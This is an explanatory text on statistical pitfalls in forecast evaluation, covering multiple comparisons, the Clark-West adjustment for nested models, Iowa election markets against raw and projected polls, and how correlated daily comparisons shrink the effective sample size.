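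Significance tests have the same problem. If the evaluator tests all three measures at 5% and reports the best result, the chance of a false positive can be as high as 15%, though it is usually lower because the measures tend to agree. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to 5% or less by dividing 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 1.7%. The sign test then needs at least seven events to reach significance, and with ten events the model's forecast has to be nearer in all ten.

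An evaluator who can choose from three measures, three benchmarks and four horizons can make 36 comparisons. If the model has no advantage in any of them, about two will still be significant at the 5% level on average.

Geer found that this was a serious problem at the weather centre, where staff compare scores for many regions, heights and forecast lengths. Across three experiments, this cause alone gave about an even chance of at least one false result. In one case, the centre repeated a set of 360 forecasts because of a software fault. The first run had shown a significant effect on seven-day forecasts in the northern hemisphere, but in the second run the effect was in the southern hemisphere instead.

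The best protection is to name one measure before seeing the outcomes, preferably the one that best reflects the harm errors cause, and to report the others alongside it. An evaluator who has already seen the results can still choose a measure on that basis and use it to test the forecasts on new events.

### Models that contain the last value as a special case

The comparison can also put the model at a disadvantage. Many models forecast a change by multiplying a predictor, such as a difference in interest rates, by a coefficient estimated from past data. If the true coefficient is zero, the model should give the same forecast as the last value, but the estimate is never exactly zero, so the model keeps predicting small, meaningless changes.

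Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, worked out how much this costs. If *c* is the actual change on an event and *d* the predicted one, the squared loss difference is

*c*² − (*c* − *d*)² = 2*cd* − *d*²

If changes are unpredictable, *cd* averages zero, so adjusting a random-walk forecast by *d* adds an average penalty of *d*² to the squared error. Clark and West put this penalty at about 10% of the mean squared error for a model that estimates only the average change from 10 past observations, and 1% with 100. The penalty grows with the number of predictors.

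The penalty is small but consistent. In one of Clark and West's simulations, a model with a useless predictor was estimated on 120 months of data and then made 144 forecasts. The no-change forecast had the lower mean squared error 90% of the time. We should therefore expect the last value to do better when the predictor is useless, and it can also do better when the predictor has some value. The usual test becomes far too cautious. Clark and West found that a test meant to have 10% false positives generally had less than 2%.

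They correct for this by adding the average of *d*² back to the loss difference. This leaves the average of 2*cd*, which is positive if predicted and actual changes tend to go in the same direction, with more weight on the large ones. They tested this on monthly changes in the dollar's rate against four currencies, using interest-rate differences as the predictor. Before the adjustment, the model had a lower mean squared error than the no-change forecast only for the Canadian dollar. After it, the evidence of predictability was significant at 5% for both the Canadian dollar and the Swiss franc, but not for the yen or the pound. Some of the last value's well-known success with exchange rates may therefore be due to estimation noise in the models it was compared with.

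The adjustment can reverse a verdict. In the eight-event example, 2*cd* adds up to 48 and *d*² to 76, which gives the −28 that counted against the model on squared error. If the model were a regression of this kind, the adjusted total would be +48, with a *t* of 1.91 and a one-sided p-value just under 0.05. Its predicted changes tended to be in the same direction as the actual ones, but they were too large, especially on event 6. That might justify more work on the model, but it would not make the existing forecasts more accurate.

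The adjustment also applies only to models whose forecast equals the last known value when their coefficients are zero. A survey of economists or a market price has no such coefficients, so its errors should not be adjusted.

Clark and McCracken (2009) test whether the two forecasts are equally accurate with the limited data that forecasters have. Most earlier tests for such models checked whether the extra predictors had any value at all, given unlimited data to estimate their coefficients. A predictor can have a small true effect and still be so hard to estimate that leaving it out gives better forecasts. An economist studying exchange rates may be satisfied to learn that the effect exists, but a company that has to convert its revenue next month would do better using the last value until it has enough data to estimate the effect well.

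## Many comparisons, few outcomes: election markets against the latest poll

An evaluator can compare a betting market with the latest poll every day of an election campaign, but the campaign has only one result. The best-known study of this kind compares market prices with hundreds of polls from five US presidential elections. Critics disputed its choice of benchmark, and the small number of elections limits both sides' conclusions.

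### Iowa prices against 964 polls

Business faculty at the University of Iowa have run the Iowa Electronic Markets since 1988. Traders can invest up to $500 of their own money. In the vote-share markets, a contract pays $1 times a candidate's share of the vote, so a price of 53 cents is a forecast of 53%.

In *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared these prices with every national poll they could find for the elections from 1988 to 2004. They paired each poll with the market's closing price on the last day of the poll's interviews, before traders could have seen its results. They left out undecided voters and third parties, and rescaled both forecasts so that the two main candidates' shares added up to 100%. Berg and Nelson were directors of the markets, so they had an interest in the result.

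Some pollsters publish "tracking" polls, which replace only part of the sample each day, so successive reports include many of the same people. Berg and colleagues kept only reports whose samples did not overlap. They counted ties as wins for the poll.

The price was nearer the result than the poll in 709 of 964 comparisons, or 74%. Its MAE was 1.82 percentage points, against 3.37 for the polls. The gap was widest more than 100 days before the election, when the price missed by an average of 2.65 points and the polls by 4.49. In the last five days, the average misses were 1.11 and 1.62 points.

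A single poll contains sampling error, so Berg and colleagues also compared the price with an average of the latest five polls. They also ran the comparison once per day instead of once per poll, carrying the latest poll forward on days without a new one. The carried-forward poll is a last-value forecast in the usual sense. The table shows how often the price was nearer.

| Election | Polls | Price nearer than single poll | Price nearer than five-poll average | Price nearer than latest poll, by day |
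|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 59 | 58% | 52% | 67% |
| 1992 | 151 | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| 1996 | 157 | 87% | 94% | 93% |
| 2000 | 229 | 76% | 76% | 83% |
| 2004 | 368 | 70% | 61% | 69% |
| All | 964 | 74% | 71% | 75% |

The last column covers 1,464 days. The 2004 election accounts for 616 of them, or 42%, because its market opened in February 2003.

Berg and colleagues used one-sided binomial tests, which are sign tests that can detect only an advantage for the market. For all 964 polls taken together, the p-value was zero to three decimal places. The 1988 election was the only one whose result was not significant on its own (p = 0.149).

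### Turning polls into forecasts

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accepted these results but rejected the latest poll as a benchmark. A price is a forecast of the vote on election day, while a poll measures how people would vote now. It is well known that early leads tend to shrink and that early polls tend to understate support for the party in power. Traders can adjust for both patterns, but raw poll figures don't include those adjustments.

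They therefore turned each poll into a forecast, using a separate regression for each of the last 200 days of the campaign:

projected vote − 50 = *α* + *β* × (poll − 50)

Both shares are for the party in power. Erikson and Wlezien estimated *α* and *β* from earlier elections only, starting with 1952, so the projections for 1988 used polls from 1952 to 1984. In the equations for 2004, *β* rises from just under 0.4 at 200 days before the election to about 0.8 at the end. If the party in power has 60% in a poll and *α* is zero, a *β* of 0.4 gives a projection of 54% and a *β* of 0.8 gives 58%. The projection goes only part of the way from the average to the last value, like the best forecast for a series that returns to an average.

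They compared both versions of the polls with the closing price on 951 days, always using a poll that had finished at least two days earlier. These are the results, with MAE in percentage points:

| Election | MAE of price | MAE of latest poll | MAE of projected poll | Price nearer than latest poll | Price nearer than projected poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.93 | 5.55 | 2.86 | 60% | 28% |
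| 1992 | 5.68 | 7.06 | 4.21 | 67% | 25% |
| 1996 | 1.01 | 5.32 | 1.76 | 92% | 64% |
| 2000 | 0.84 | 3.08 | 1.16 | 88% | 62% |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.79 | 65% | 41% |
| All | 2.41 | 4.46 | 2.13 | 75% | 45% |

The price has a relative MAE of 0.54 against the latest poll and 1.13 against the projected poll. The prices and outcomes are the same in both comparisons, so the reversal is due entirely to the change of benchmark.

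Neither paper gives an RMSE for these prices. RMSE would probably favour the projections by more than MAE does, because the price's largest errors were in 1988 and 1992, when the projections did better. If all the errors within each election had been the same size, the relative RMSE against the projections would be 1.27.

Berg and colleagues used raw polls for three reasons. They wanted their results to apply also to subjects without a long enough record of polls to estimate an adjustment. Election forecasters disagreed about which adjustment was best. And the media report raw polls, which the public treats as evidence of the likely result.

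These are good reasons if the question is whether a newspaper reader would do better to look at the price than at the latest poll. The price was clearly the better guide over these five elections. If the question is whether traders know something that isn't in the polls, the projected poll is the right benchmark, because anyone with a record of past polls could have calculated it. But Erikson and Wlezien designed their method after all five elections. Although they could not have used later results to estimate *α* and *β*, those results could have influenced their choice of the form of the equation or the starting year.

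Adjusting only the polls may seem unfair, so Erikson and Wlezien also adjusted the price in each election according to how prices had related to results in the other four. The projected polls were still nearer on 64% of days, and were ahead in four of the five elections. An adjustment based on four elections is very rough, though, and may well have made the prices less accurate.

The prices did contain some information that the projections lacked. The result was on the price's side of the projected poll 58% of the time, but in 14% of cases the price overshot the result by so much that the projection was still nearer by the midpoint rule. But part of the price's success came from not moving with odd polls. When Erikson and Wlezien averaged the projections over a week, the result was on the price's side only 52% of the time. The weekly average had an MAE of 1.7 points and was nearer than the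 price on 63% of days.

### One result per election

Suppose that for ten days in a row the latest poll puts a candidate on 57% and the market price implies 52%. The midpoint is 54.5%, so the price is nearer on all ten days if the candidate gets 54% of the vote, and on none of them if the candidate gets 55%. Because the two forecasts and the outcome are the same each day, the ten days repeat a single comparison.

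Real prices and polls move during a campaign, but wins and losses still come in long runs. In 1988, the Iowa price was nearer to the result than 13 of the 14 polls taken more than 100 days before the election, but nearer than only one of the 13 taken between 32 and 65 days before. If these polls were independent, the first record would be strong evidence for the market (one-sided p = 0.001) and the second strong evidence against it (p = 0.002). In 1992, the market overestimated George H. W. Bush's vote until the last days of the campaign. Erikson and Wlezien suggest that traders may have relied on a well-known economic model that predicted a comfortable Bush victory. If so, one mistaken belief affected months of comparisons.

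The clearest example comes from Iowa's other type of market, in which a contract paid $1 if the candidate won the most votes nationally. Erikson and Wlezien converted their projections into probabilities of winning. Over 188 days of the 2000 campaign, the price was nearer to the outcome on only 30% of days. Al Gore narrowly won the popular vote, so the nearer forecast each day was the one that gave him the higher probability. If George W. Bush had won it, every comparison would have reversed, and the price would have been nearer on about 70% of days.

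A standard formula estimates how much information such repeated comparisons contain. Take a group of *m* loss differences, each with variance *s*², and let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum has *m* terms of *s*² and *m*(*m* − 1) terms of *rs*², so dividing by *m*² gives

Variance of the group's average = *s*² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] / *m*

If the differences were independent, this would be *s*²/*m*. The correlation therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, a figure that *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* calls the design effect. For *n* comparisons in equal and independent groups of *m*, the number of independent comparisons that would give the same precision is

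Effective number = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Medical researchers face the same problem when they study many patients from a few clinics. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that if all the patients in a clinic were identical, there would be no point in measuring more than one. According to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, even a correlation of 0.01 within groups of 1,000 makes the standard error about 3.3 times as large.

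The 951 market days average about 190 per election. The table gives the effective number of days for several values of *r*. Erikson and Wlezien reported a *t*-statistic of over 11 for the advantage of their weekly average over the price, so the last column shows what a *t* of 11 would become after allowing for the correlation.

| Correlation within an election (*r*) | Effective number of comparisons | *t* of 11 becomes |
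|---|---|---|
| 0 | 951 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 329 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 48 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.8 |

At *r* = 0.9, the 951 days carry about as much information as six independent comparisons. Erikson and Wlezien acknowledged the problem in a footnote to their *t*-statistic, writing that "we should not pretend that the separate daily observations comprise independent events" and that their inferences came from only five elections.

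Nobody has published *r* for these data, but the differences between elections allow a rough estimate for the closeness count. The share of days on which the price was nearer varies between elections about as much as an *r* of 0.10 to 0.15 would imply. The 951 days would then be equivalent to about 35 to 45 independent comparisons. Five elections are too few to estimate this well, so the true figure could easily be as low as 5 or as high as 100. The formula also unrealistically treats consecutive days as no more alike than days months apart.

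A simpler method is to count each election once. On both MAE and the closeness count, the market was more accurate than the latest poll in all five elections and more accurate than the projected poll in two of the five. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.06 for five out of five, and two out of five is as close to an even split as five elections allow.

A *t*-test on the differences in MAE, one per election, also takes their size into account. Against the latest poll, the market's MAE was lower by 1.62, 1.38, 4.31, 2.24 and 0.63 points, which gives p = 0.03. Against the projected poll, it was higher by 1.07 and 1.47 points in the first two elections, lower by 0.75 and 0.32 in the next two, and higher by 0.10 in the last, which gives p = 0.49.

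The evidence that the price was a better forecast than the latest poll is therefore fairly good, though much weaker than you might expect from 964 polls. There is no good evidence that the price was better than the projected poll, or the reverse. Five elections are too few to support Erikson and Wlezien's conclusion that polls "dominate" the markets when read properly. Even their weekly average, which was ahead in four of the five elections, gets a p-value of 0.38 from the sign test.

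Getting more outcomes requires studying more elections. *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) uses prices from the eve of 16 presidential elections between 1936 and 2008, taken from Wall Street betting, London bookmakers and modern electronic markets. It fits one regression that predicts the vote from the polls and another that uses the betting odds. On these 16 elections, the poll regression had an RMSE of 2.57 points and the odds regression 4.36. When both predictors were in the same regression, the odds added nothing useful to the polls.

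This is better evidence because each election counts once, but it covers only the eve of the election, when traders have little left to anticipate. It therefore isn't evidence about prices in June. The odds also measured each candidate's chance of winning, which is an indirect way to forecast a share of the vote.

Erikson and Wlezien mention a study by Rothschild of state-level races from 2008 that adjusted both prices and polls and favoured the markets. These races provide many more results than a single national vote, but they all came from one election year, so a late national swing would have moved many of them in the same direction.

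### Overlapping forecasts and shared shocks

Forecasts of different outcomes can also be dependent if the same news affects both. In *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, Krüger and Plett (2022) studied 1,307 errors in forecasts of Germany's annual economic growth, but these errors concerned only about 32 years, from 1991 to 2022. The forecasts were made between two years before the end of the target year and its last day.

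Krüger and Plett show that, in a simple model of the economy, two forecast errors are independent if the periods between each forecast and the end of its target year do not overlap. This condition holds for a forecast of 2022 made at the start of 2022 and a forecast of 2023 made at the start of 2023. If both forecasts were made in July 2022, the periods would overlap, and a shock that autumn would affect both errors. The effective number of outcomes may therefore be even smaller than the number of target years.

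Overlap is also a problem when the horizon is fixed. Suppose an evaluator makes forty monthly forecasts, each for a value twelve months later. Two consecutive forecasts share eleven of their twelve months, and at most four of the forty have no months in common. If the series is a random walk with normally distributed changes, the last value's mean squared error over these forty forecasts is about as uncertain as it would be over five independent ones. Forty monthly forecasts made one month ahead would not overlap.

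A shock can also affect many series at once. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2020) compared OECD and IMF growth forecasts for 29 countries. The 2008 financial crisis produced a shared pattern in the loss differences. In 13 countries, the OECD tended to be more accurate in 2008 and the IMF more accurate in the recovery. Because the same shock affected those 13 results in 2008, they are not 13 independent pieces of evidence about which organisation forecasts better.

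They also compared the IMF's forecasts of next year's inflation with the last value in 127 countries from 1991 to 2019. The last value's MAE was 0.45 percentage points lower. Treating the countries as independent gives a p-value of 0.04. One of their alternative tests in effect averages the countries' loss differences within each year and measures how much the averages vary from year to year. This allows for shocks that affect many countries at once and raises the p-value to 0.09.

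Allowing for common shocks made more difference when Akgun and colleagues tested OECD members and other countries as two groups. The IMF's forecasts were more accurate than the last value for the OECD countries and less accurate for the others. The test of whether the two were equally accurate in both groups gave a statistic of 8.16 (p = 0.02) when it treated countries as independent, but only 3.23 (p = 0.20) after allowing for common shocks. Akgun and colleagues also left out five countries with extreme inflation. The last value had done very badly in at least one year for four of these, so leaving them out probably improved its results.

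### Superforecasters against Polymarket

A recent comparison of interest-rate forecasts has the same structure as the Iowa study. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts from a panel of "Superforecasters", compared the panel with the prediction market Polymarket. Karvetski reports in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* that the panel scored better on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts. Those forecasts covered only 25 meetings of the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan.

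The forecasts were probabilities that a bank would raise, hold or cut its rate. Karvetski scored them with the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, with 1 for the actual decision and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. The 76% is therefore how often the Brier score was better, not how often a predicted number was nearer the outcome.

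Over all days, the panel's average score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159. Some meetings had many more daily forecasts than others, so Karvetski also averaged the scores within each meeting before averaging across meetings. The panel still led, with 0.102 to Polymarket's 0.126, so its lead did not depend on the meetings with the most forecasts.

With about 70 daily forecasts per meeting and an *r* of 0.9, the 1,756 forecasts carry about as much information as 28 independent ones. That is far more than the Iowa study's five elections could provide, and enough to detect a large advantage. But Karvetski does not report a significance test or how many of the 25 meetings the panel won. The panel would need at least 18 wins to pass the sign test. That threshold assumes the meetings are independent, but the four banks often respond to the same news about energy prices or the world economy.

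Karvetski is Good Judgment's senior data scientist, and the company competes with prediction markets. According to the article, the comparison includes every meeting and day for which both sides had forecasts, which leaves less room to pick favourable cases. Publishing the two average scores for each meeting would let outsiders check whether the panel was usually better or owed its lead to a few meetings.
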